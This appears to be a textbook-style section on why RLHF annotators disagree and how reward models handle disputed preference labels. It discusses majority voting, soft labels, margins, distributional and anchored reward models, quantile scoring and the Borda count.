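Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several judgements of each pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs, saying which response was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

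Annotators diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that they chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The weighted κ was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so squared disagreement was 73% and 61% of what chance would produce. HelpSteer2's original public release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who used it saw less disagreement than there had been among the annotators.

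These shares are larger than a disagreement rate between two people because a single dissenter can make a pair diverge. If each annotator had an 83% chance of choosing the more popular response in every pair, at least one of four would dissent on 52% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues also found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

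To find out why annotators disagree, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
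| Format | Two styles of hot pot: a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different verses | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong method for a question in number theory | 14% | 24% |
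| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Physical punishment of pets: a warning against it or a list of methods | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model | A garbled sum: "not possible" or an attempt to interpret it | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as complexity, length or an unclear prompt, and that most reflect individual tastes, not annotators' errors. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The table describes how the responses differ, and annotators could plausibly disagree about length because their tastes differ. But an annotator who preferred the 356-word necklace answer may have only skimmed it. Reading a pair afterwards doesn't show whether the annotator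 would make the same choice again.

Labelling the causes also involved some judgement. The three researchers' agreement (κ) on the full set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

### How reward models treat disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models with 8 billion parameters on the majority's choices and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher. On MultiPref, this averaged 0.786 when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice and 0.798 when annotators preferred different responses, so the model was as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. The average fell to 0.66 when most annotators had called the pair a tie, which suggests that the model could to some extent identify equally good responses, but not pairs that divided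 annotators.

Majority voting is part of the reason, because a 4–0 vote and a 3–1 vote give the reward model the same label. Training on every individual label lowered the model's confidence to 0.67 on agreed pairs and 0.58 on ties, but Zhang and colleagues report that it still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. Disputed responses may also differ in more obvious ways than tied ones do. A reward model that has learned to favour longer answers will give the two necklace answers very different scores, even if half the annotators prefer the short one.

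The result was less stark on HelpSteer2 for a reward model trained to predict the average ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties.

As with the two goldfish poems, training with a small β can turn such a probability into a near certainty, and the policy would then almost never produce the response that the other annotators preferred. Zhang and colleagues instead propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response.

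### Telling mistakes from tastes

To find out why annotators disagree, developers can show them the same pair again some days later, insert attention checks (items with an obvious answer, meant to catch people who aren't reading) and ask for their reasons.

| Source of the disagreement | Choice on the same pair later | Attention check | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Often changes | May fail | Misdescribes a response or misses a flaw |
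| No settled preference | Often changes | Passes | Vague, or changes with the choice |
| Real difference in what people want | Usually stays the same | Passes | Clear, but unlike other annotators' reasons |

No single check can establish that annotators who disagree want different things. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass every attention check and repeat their choices reliably, so they would appear to want different things. But they might agree completely if the question named one of the two qualities. Only asking for their reasons or interviewing them would reveal the misunderstanding.

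An annotator can also read attentively and still make a strange choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read before they chose. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, and participants moved the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each pair. One prompt asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other claimed that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. One annotator lingered over that claim and still chose the response containing it.

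In 54% of trials, participants went back to a section they had already read, most often the response they then chose. Annotators who re-read tended to agree more with others, whereas long reading times and long paths between the sections were associated with lower agreement. De Langis and colleagues interpret the long paths as a sign of uncertainty. These are only correlations, and difficult pairs may cause both slow reading and disagreement. Participants also tended to skip the ends of responses. An annotator who does this can miss an error in the last paragraph and still pass an attention check.

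### Whether people repeat their choices

Preference datasets rarely include repeated judgements, because developers usually prefer to spend money on new pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a small test of how consistent such judgements are. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

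If a person independently picks their usual favourite with probability q each time, they repeat their choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q = 0.8. If all annotators shared the same favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, two different annotators would also agree 68% of the time. Instability could therefore produce an agreement rate in the usual range even if annotators had identical tastes.

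The test is too small to show how much of the disagreement comes from people changing their own answers. Sampling error alone puts the share of choices that participants repeated anywhere from about 57 to 79%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 75 choices came from only ten people. A second answer of "about the same" counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. Participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers used only the "much better" choices to train and test their model. Stiennon and colleagues had found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that including them still improved a reward model's accuracy.

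Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students rate individual responses from Bai and colleagues' data and, at another time, choose between the same responses in pairs. Two students annotated each of the 720 pairs. Students' choices matched the order implied by their own ratings 60% of the time, and two students comparing the same pair agreed 59% of the time.

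These percentages, which make people look no more consistent with themselves than with others, count any switch to or from "neither response was better" as disagreement. Students reversed their own preference in only about 12% of cases, whereas two different students chose opposite responses in 19%. The κ was 0.50 within a person and 0.40 between people. There may therefore be some real differences between the students, in addition to considerable inconsistency in each student's own answers.

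The same study found little overlap (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1) between the pairs with strong disagreement in one format and those with strong disagreement in the other. Much of this mismatch may be chance, since each pair had two annotators, but it suggests that whether a pair is disputed depends partly on how the question is asked.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research into opinion surveys to argue that some labels don't record a preference that existed before the question was asked. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested that they had no opinion to measure. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever features the question brings to mind.

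The team looked for signs of this in PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated responses on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases where one annotator had given the same response to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a simple reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

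The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, 4 to errors in doing the task and 1 to a real but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only cases they had selected for being inconsistent. The categories also depend on the content. A changing score for a greeting counts as the absence of a preference because a greeting gives people little reason to prefer anything. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content belonged in this category is therefore close to true by definition.

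Careless clicking could also explain the scores for "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. This counts against a few careless people causing the problem, but it doesn't rule out lapses of attention by people who are usually careful.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The team found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Annotators' two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. In the most extreme case, someone gave one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a rating of 100 and a reworded version a rating of 0. (The paper also gives a higher overall rate of inconsistency, 36%, but that includes four pairs in which one prompt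 really was more harmful.)

This inconsistency affects majority votes. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the errors don't cancel out.

But this doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also change some majorities, so the 18.6% has to be compared with that rate to measure the effect of inconsistency. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may also be arithmetic. An annotator who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency would favour strict annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found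 that leaving out annotators with lower agreement didn't help.

A simpler defence of unstable labels is that they can reflect weak preferences. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a small difference in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the responses, because the reward model may then learn to reward that feature. They also accept that comparing two concrete responses is often easier than judging an abstract quality such as harmfulness, so ordinary comparisons may be more stable than harm ratings.

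### What a label is supposed to be

Even when annotators choose attentively and consistently, they may consider both responses acceptable, and the comparison doesn't record this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge each response as acceptable or not, with three responses and three annotators per prompt. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

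For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that a system that keeps only the most popular response discards others that also have majority support. They interpret the pattern as evidence of coexisting cultural, historical and regional points of view.

The 79% is weak evidence for that interpretation. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The written justifications, some of which appeal to local or cultural considerations, are better evidence that points of view differ. The study also doesn't show that a reward model would discard the other responses, since the model scores every response and could score two almost equally.

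Whether a disagreement is a problem depends on the role the developer wants annotators to play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

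Suppose two of three annotators prefer the short necklace answer. If they are extending the developer's judgement, the developer can overrule them. If they are reporting the public's taste, the 2–1 split is the finding, and keeping only the majority label loses part of it. If they are casting votes, the short answer may win, but only if the annotators are a fair sample of the people they represent. For a factual question, such as whether a summary contains an error, the majority is more likely to be right than one annotator, provided each is right more than half the time and they don't all make the same mistake.

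The same distinction determines when a low κ is a warning sign. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when annotators are trying to match the developer's judgements or establish a fact, because there is a standard they should converge on. It is the wrong check for public taste or votes, where representative annotators may well disagree and removing those who do would make the data worse.

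Coyne classifies Ouyang and colleagues' project as extension. They described the model as aligned with their own preferences, and when hiring annotators they counted it against applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. He classifies Bai and colleagues' project as evidence, because they chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and dialogue and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. The crowdworkers' 63% agreement with the researchers is therefore less clearly a failure than it would have been for Ouyang and colleagues.

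He also suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain low agreement. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't say whether to follow company policy, public opinion or their own views. But their annotators agreed with each other more often than Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with the researchers, perhaps because Ouyang and colleagues also gave detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room.

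Coyne's main recommendation is to divide annotation into separate questions and decide what kind of answer each one needs. *Safe RLHF* (2023) provides some evidence that this reduces disagreement. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they judged helpfulness and safety together. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Part of the original disagreement was therefore about how to weigh the two qualities. With separate questions, annotators no longer have to decide this, but the developer still does before training a policy on both sets of labels.

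## Training on disputed labels

If six in ten annotators prefer one answer to another, a developer can train the reward model as though all ten did. The developer can instead use the 60/40 split as the training target, or train the model to predict how much people's opinions of each answer vary.

### Removing the disagreement

Majority voting records which response won but not by how much. Suppose 60% of people would choose response A in each of many similar pairs. With three annotators per pair, A wins the vote in about 65% of the pairs, and with 101 annotators it wins in about 98%. A reward model trained on the results learns those higher figures, so asking more people makes it more confident about a question that divides them.

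Developers can also filter out labels that look wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* for the reward model that led the RewardBench 2 table above. They collected 40 million public preference pairs, almost all containing text written by language models, and kept 26 million.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, a language model described the task, rated how controversial it was and drafted a guideline for judging it. For a small share of the pairs, human annotators checked these notes and chose the better response, using search engines to verify facts and language models to test code. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. Each round concentrated on pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong.

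The second stage was automated. A pair kept its label if it matched the reward model's prediction; otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A further check compared labels with the predictions of a second reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a trial on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. Annotators who followed the full protocol, with notes and tools, raised the average score by 3.2 points, while those who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4. Filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1 points.

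Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of pairs they had discarded and added them to the training data, which raised the average to 88.6. Many of the original labels were probably wrong, since about three quarters of the pairs in the first stage concerned objective questions. For matters of taste, the same procedure can delete a minority's view. Suppose the data contain 100 pairs, each with a long answer, a short answer and one label, and 60 labels favour the short answer. The reward model learns to predict "short", so the filter keeps those 60 labels and sends the other 40 to the language models. If the language models agree with the reward model, the 40 labels are discarded. If the developer then reverses them and adds them back, all 100 labels favour the short answer.

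Accuracy can't reveal this loss, because a reward model that predicts the majority's choice on every pair gets the highest possible score. On PPE Preference, a benchmark built from users' votes between chatbot answers, the best earlier open models scored 64.2% and the new one scored 77.3%. This gain shows that curation helped to predict typical choices, but not whose choices the filter removed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guidelines may miss minority preferences and that they did not rigorously check the reversed labels.

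### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split by using the share of annotators who chose a response as the training target. Let d be the score difference r(A) − r(B). For a 60/40 split, the loss is

L(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d).

Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, which is zero when σ(d) = 0.6. The best gap is therefore

d = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

With the majority's label, the slope of the loss would be σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every gap d. The loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and only the other data or the end of training would stop the gap from growing.

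Treating each annotator's choice as a separate training example gives the same average loss as using soft labels, because the losses for six examples favouring A and four favouring B add up to ten times L(d). Soft labels therefore have an advantage over majority votes, but not over individual labels.

The same gap of 0.41 fits two different groups of people. In one group, 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the other, everyone slightly prefers A but chooses inconsistently, picking it 60% of the time. A policy that always writes A gives 40% of the first group the response they always reject, but gives everyone in the second group the response they slightly prefer. The share of votes is the same in both cases, but asking the same people again would distinguish them.

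A soft label also doesn't ensure that the policy keeps writing both responses. As with the goldfish poems, a small β magnifies the preference, and at β = 0.1 the 60/40 split becomes about 58 to 1.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) compared reward models trained on majority labels with reward models trained on soft labels. It used four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, where the preferences come from ten reward models instead of human annotators. The metric was cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability a model gives to the correct response. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69.

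For reward models with 1 billion parameters, soft labels lowered cross-entropy on RewardBench for three of the four datasets. The largest fall was for PersonalLLM, from 1.28 to 0.72, which is still slightly worse than always predicting 50%. Accuracy rose for two datasets and fell for two. The researchers also left out the hardest cases. They counted a tie as half a vote for each response and dropped every pair whose votes were evenly split, including pairs that everyone had called a tie.

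### Margins

A margin keeps the majority's label but changes how far apart training pushes the scores:

L = −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l) − m),

where y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected responses and m is larger when annotators agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, set m to 1 for a unanimous vote, 0 for an even split and 0.2 for six votes to four. If the current gap is 0.7, the slope of the loss is −0.57 for a unanimous vote and −0.38 for a vote of six to four, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly when people agree. But for any m, the loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap grows. Unlike a soft label, the margin sets no target probability.

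Collecting ten human votes for every pair would have been too expensive, so the team sampled ten judgements from one language model, Llama 3 70B. They tested the method on 150 pairs. For each pair, three people estimated how many of ten people would prefer each response. The correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, and hardly changed on the other 44.

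The improvement is about as large as the sampling error of one correlation from 106 pairs, although testing both reward models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The test also relied on guesses about other people's choices. The margins depend on repeated samples from one language model, which vary because the model's output is random, and that variation need not match how much people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues themselves say the evidence is mixed on whether language models can represent varied preferences.

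### A distribution of reward for each response

To represent disagreement separately from quality, a reward model can predict a range of opinions about each response. In the usual version, response A has a mean reward μA and a standard deviation σA, and the reward that a person gives it is a draw from that normal distribution. The difference between independent draws for A and B is also normal, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². Therefore

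P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (The symbol σ with a subscript is a standard deviation here, not the logistic function.) If poem A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and poem B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The model predicts that about 66% of people will choose A.

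Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed training language-model reward models in this way. They also proved that ordinary reward models rank responses by Borda count, their average share of wins. They studied what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received. The loss is −log Φ of the ratio above, with the chosen response as A. In a second version, the model gives each response a probability for each of several fixed reward values, so opinions need not follow a bell curve.

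The paper states that the spread in predicted values is not meant to represent a lack of data and may remain even with unlimited comparisons. In a simulation, options were numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equalled its number. Above 0.8, its value was either twice its number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The model correctly predicted a wide spread only for options above 0.8.

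For a whole dataset, they measured how much of the variation in reward the responses themselves explain:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²]).

They applied this to Bai and colleagues' data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The reward model had no information about which instruction each annotator had followed, but its predicted spread still reflected the mixture.

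### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

Doubling both poems' means and standard deviations gives a ratio of 2/5, which is still 0.4. In general, for any positive constant c,

(cμA − cμB) / √(c²σA² + c²σB²) = (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²).

Comparisons alone don't determine the unit of the model's means μ and standard deviations σ. As in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to both means also leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the unit and the constant can both differ between prompts. A standard deviation of 2 for a poem and 1 for a tax explanation therefore doesn't show that opinions of the poem are more divided.

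Datasets with few responses per prompt leave even more undetermined. With two responses, the labels supply one probability, but the model must estimate two means and two standard deviations. Swapping the two poems' standard deviations wouldn't change the prediction of 66%, so one comparison can't show which poem is controversial, however many people make it. Once the zero and unit of the scale are fixed, n responses still have 2n − 2 unknowns. Comparing every pair supplies n(n − 1)/2 probabilities, which is fewer than the number of unknowns unless there are at least four responses. With fewer than four, the predicted spreads depend on how the network generalises from other prompts.

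### Fixing the scale with anchors

Fang and colleagues, in May 2026, proposed adding labels on single responses. Each label states whether a response's reward exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which sorts responses into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people whose reward for the response exceeds each threshold, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

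In this example, the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, then z₁ is about 1, z₂ is 0, and both μ and σ are 1. If the shares for another response are 69% and 50%, z₁ is about 0.5, so μ is again 1 but σ is 2. When comparing the two, people would choose each response equally often, but their opinions of the second vary twice as much.

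The training loss is the soft-label loss on comparisons plus 0.1 times the cross-entropy on the three categories. In a simulation where the anchor labels came from the same distribution of opinions as the comparisons, the method recovered both the means and the spreads, while a model trained on comparisons alone did not.

The four real datasets had no human anchor labels, so the researchers scored the responses with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter reward models, with RewardBench first in each cell and PPE Preference second. The anchors come from the Skywork model, which gave the best results at this size.

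| Training data | Majority label | Soft label | Mean and spread | Mean, spread and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6 / 56.2 | 44.7 / 55.6 | 48.1 / 56.8 | 67.0 / 56.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5 / 57.4 | 72.2 / 57.3 | 68.7 / 56.3 | 74.9 / 57.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8 / 59.0 | 69.1 / 59.0 | 65.7 / 58.0 | 71.6 / 60.2 |
| PersonalLLM | 68.6 / 58.5 | 71.3 / 57.5 | 70.6 / 57.8 | 71.7 / 58.8 |

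Predicting a spread without anchors was no better overall than using a single score. With anchors, accuracy on RewardBench was 0.4 to 8.4 points higher than with the best alternative. On PPE Preference, which records people's choices, the improvement was at most 1.2 points.

These gains may have little to do with identifying the spread. The Skywork model that supplied the anchors scores 93% on RewardBench, so its labels carry much information about quality, and none of the other methods received them. A fairer comparison would add the same labels to a model that predicts a single score. The 8-billion-parameter results also suggest that the anchors mainly transfer knowledge. The model trained on HelpSteer2 without anchors reached 88.2% on RewardBench, more than either DeepSeek judge, and adding anchors changed its score by at most 0.6 points.

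The anchors also don't measure what the theory requires. In the equations, q₁ and q₂ are shares of people, but in the experiments one scorer gave each response one score, so the labels contain no differences of opinion. The researchers also set the DeepSeek models' temperature to zero to minimise random variation. If the reward model can't predict whether a response falls in the top quarter of the scores, its predicted spread widens, but this reflects uncertainty about the scorer rather than disagreement between people. Anchor labels from several people per response would avoid this problem.

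### Spotting disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues fixed the unit of reward in another way, by using the annotators' ties and strengths of preference. Their reward model treats a reward difference below 0.5 as a tie, between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and above 1.5 as a significant one. Because these cut-offs are fixed, multiplying every mean and spread by a constant changes the model's predictions.

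This lets the model distinguish indifference from a split in opinion. Suppose two responses have equal mean rewards, so that people choose each equally often. If the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will report a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will report a tie and 45% will report a significant preference for one response or the other. A model that predicts only the winner gives each response a 50% chance in both cases.

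During training, the method also assumes that a person's rewards for two responses are more strongly correlated when more annotators call the pair a tie. It identifies disputed pairs by comparing the gap between the two mean rewards with the spread of each.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

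| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, earlier loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, with ties and strengths | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The researchers treated a small gap between a Bradley–Terry model's scores as the sign of a dispute. This method detected disputes slightly worse than guessing, even when the model was trained on all the labels. Their best distributional models scored about 0.16 higher, and the mean-and-spread model did so without losing accuracy in predicting the preferred response.

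An AUROC of 0.65 is still low for practical use. If the dispute scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the disputed pairs would also flag about 29% of the agreed ones. The new loss clearly improved on Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss on MultiPref, but only slightly on HelpSteer2. The earlier loss predicted the preferred response on MultiPref with only 53% accuracy, although Siththaranjan and colleagues had found it about as accurate as an ordinary reward model. The comparison may therefore have used a poorly trained version of the earlier method.

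### Probabilities over nine ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bell curve with a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response, and the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 form the distribution. The probability that response A beats response B is the sum, over every rating i, of the probability that A receives i multiplied by the probability that B receives less than i.

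The model can represent a response that half of people rate 9 and half rate 1, but comparisons alone don't show that opinions are this divided. If the model gives A a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4, and always gives B a 5, it predicts a 60/40 split exactly. It predicts the same split if it always gives A a 5 and gives B a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4. Either solution minimises the loss, even if everyone had the same weak preference for A and chose inconsistently. The formula doesn't count equal ratings as half a win, so the loss also discourages the model from giving both responses the same middling rating.

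The researchers also label some responses as good, normal or bad, and train the model to concentrate its probability on ratings of 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. These labels tie the ratings to an absolute standard. The expected calibration error for sorting RewardBench responses into the three levels was 10.6% without this training and 5.2% with it.

The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks without the quality labels and 73.9 with them. GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison, averaged 71.3. Replacing the new loss with Bradley–Terry lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. These results support using the method to predict quality.

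Chen and colleagues describe the width of their model's predicted distribution as a measure of the model's confidence and also as a way to represent conflicting annotators. Their benchmark results don't support the claim that the distribution captures disagreement between people. The training data gave one preferred response per pair, and the benchmarks tested accuracy and calibration, not how widely people's ratings of a response varied. A developer can't tell from the width alone whether it reflects the model's confidence or disagreement between annotators.

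### Acting on a predicted spread

A developer who trusts the predicted spread can leave disputed pairs out of training or testing. Zhang and colleagues tried this on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to users' requests. They used their rating model to rank the prompts by how likely people were to give the responses extreme ratings. Of the 50 highest-ranked prompts, 21 involved a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were unclear requests. The model can therefore find prompts worth reviewing, but the researchers didn't test whether leaving such pairs out of training improves a policy.

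The policy could also ask the user what they want. This suits unclear requests, which accounted for about a fifth of the disagreements in the previous section's table, and a user can easily say whether they want a short answer. However, the spread doesn't show what to ask, and the reward may discourage asking. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to ambiguous prompts out of 10, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Among the unclear WildBench prompts, one of the models asked for clarification in six cases, and its response lost in five of them. A developer who used such a judge as the reward would probably train the policy to stop asking questions.

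The third option is to optimise a low quantile, which means scoring a response by the reward that only a small share q of people would fall below:

r_q = μ + Φ⁻¹(q) · σ.

For q = 0.1, the quantile is μ − 1.28σ. Suppose half of people give a joke a reward of 3 and half give it −1, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. A plain answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The joke has the higher mean, but its low quantile is −1.56, while the plain answer's is 0.24. A policy trained on the low quantile therefore prefers the plain answer, which avoids offending half of its users but withholds the joke from the half who would have liked it.

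Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this option on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. For each prompt, the reward model scored one safe response and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts. The version with fixed reward values preferred it for 32.1% when scored by mean reward, but for only 13.4% when scored by the 0.01 quantile, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The same change in scoring reduced the mean-and-variance model's rate from 30.5% to 20.3%, but also lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. The test covered only the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of a trained policy.

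Caution works well there because the disagreement came from two sets of instructions and the developer had good reason to prioritise safety. It is harder to justify when people simply have different tastes. A quantile also treats all reasons for a low reward alike, so a rhyme that some people dislike can count against a response as much as dangerous advice.

Fang and colleagues also found that selecting by lower quantiles gave better responses in best-of-n, with n up to 64. In their PPO runs, the gold score stayed high with anchored reward models but fell quickly with models trained on majority labels or with an unanchored spread. The gold model was an ordinary reward model with one score per response. These results show less exploitation by that measure, but they do not show whether the policy served people with minority tastes better.

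The quantile formula resembles the penalties that ensembles apply when their members disagree, but those penalties are meant to respond to a lack of data, while the quantile formula is meant to respond to differences of opinion. The spread predicted by a single distributional reward model can't reliably show where the model lacks data. It may be narrow for a Welsh poem simply because the training data included no disagreements about Welsh poems.

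A developer could train several distributional reward models and apply the variance identity from the first section. The variance of their predicted means would estimate uncertainty from a lack of data, and the average of their predicted variances would estimate disagreement among annotators. This only works if the models' rewards share the same zero and unit, which comparisons alone don't guarantee.

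## One score for people who want different things

An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score whoever is asking. When annotators want different things, fitting that score to their choices also decides whose preferences prevail. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that reward models rank responses by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that reward models apply this rule even when developers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

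### Why the scores follow the Borda count

For one prompt with a fixed set of possible responses, let p(a, b) be the share of people who choose a over b. The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and the model can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the model scores a above b exactly when a has a higher average share of wins against the other responses than b does.

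The proof rests on the fact that the slope of the loss with respect to every score is zero at the minimum. Each comparison contributes the predicted probability minus the actual result, so for every response a

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the other responses c. The left side is the total of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the total that a really had.

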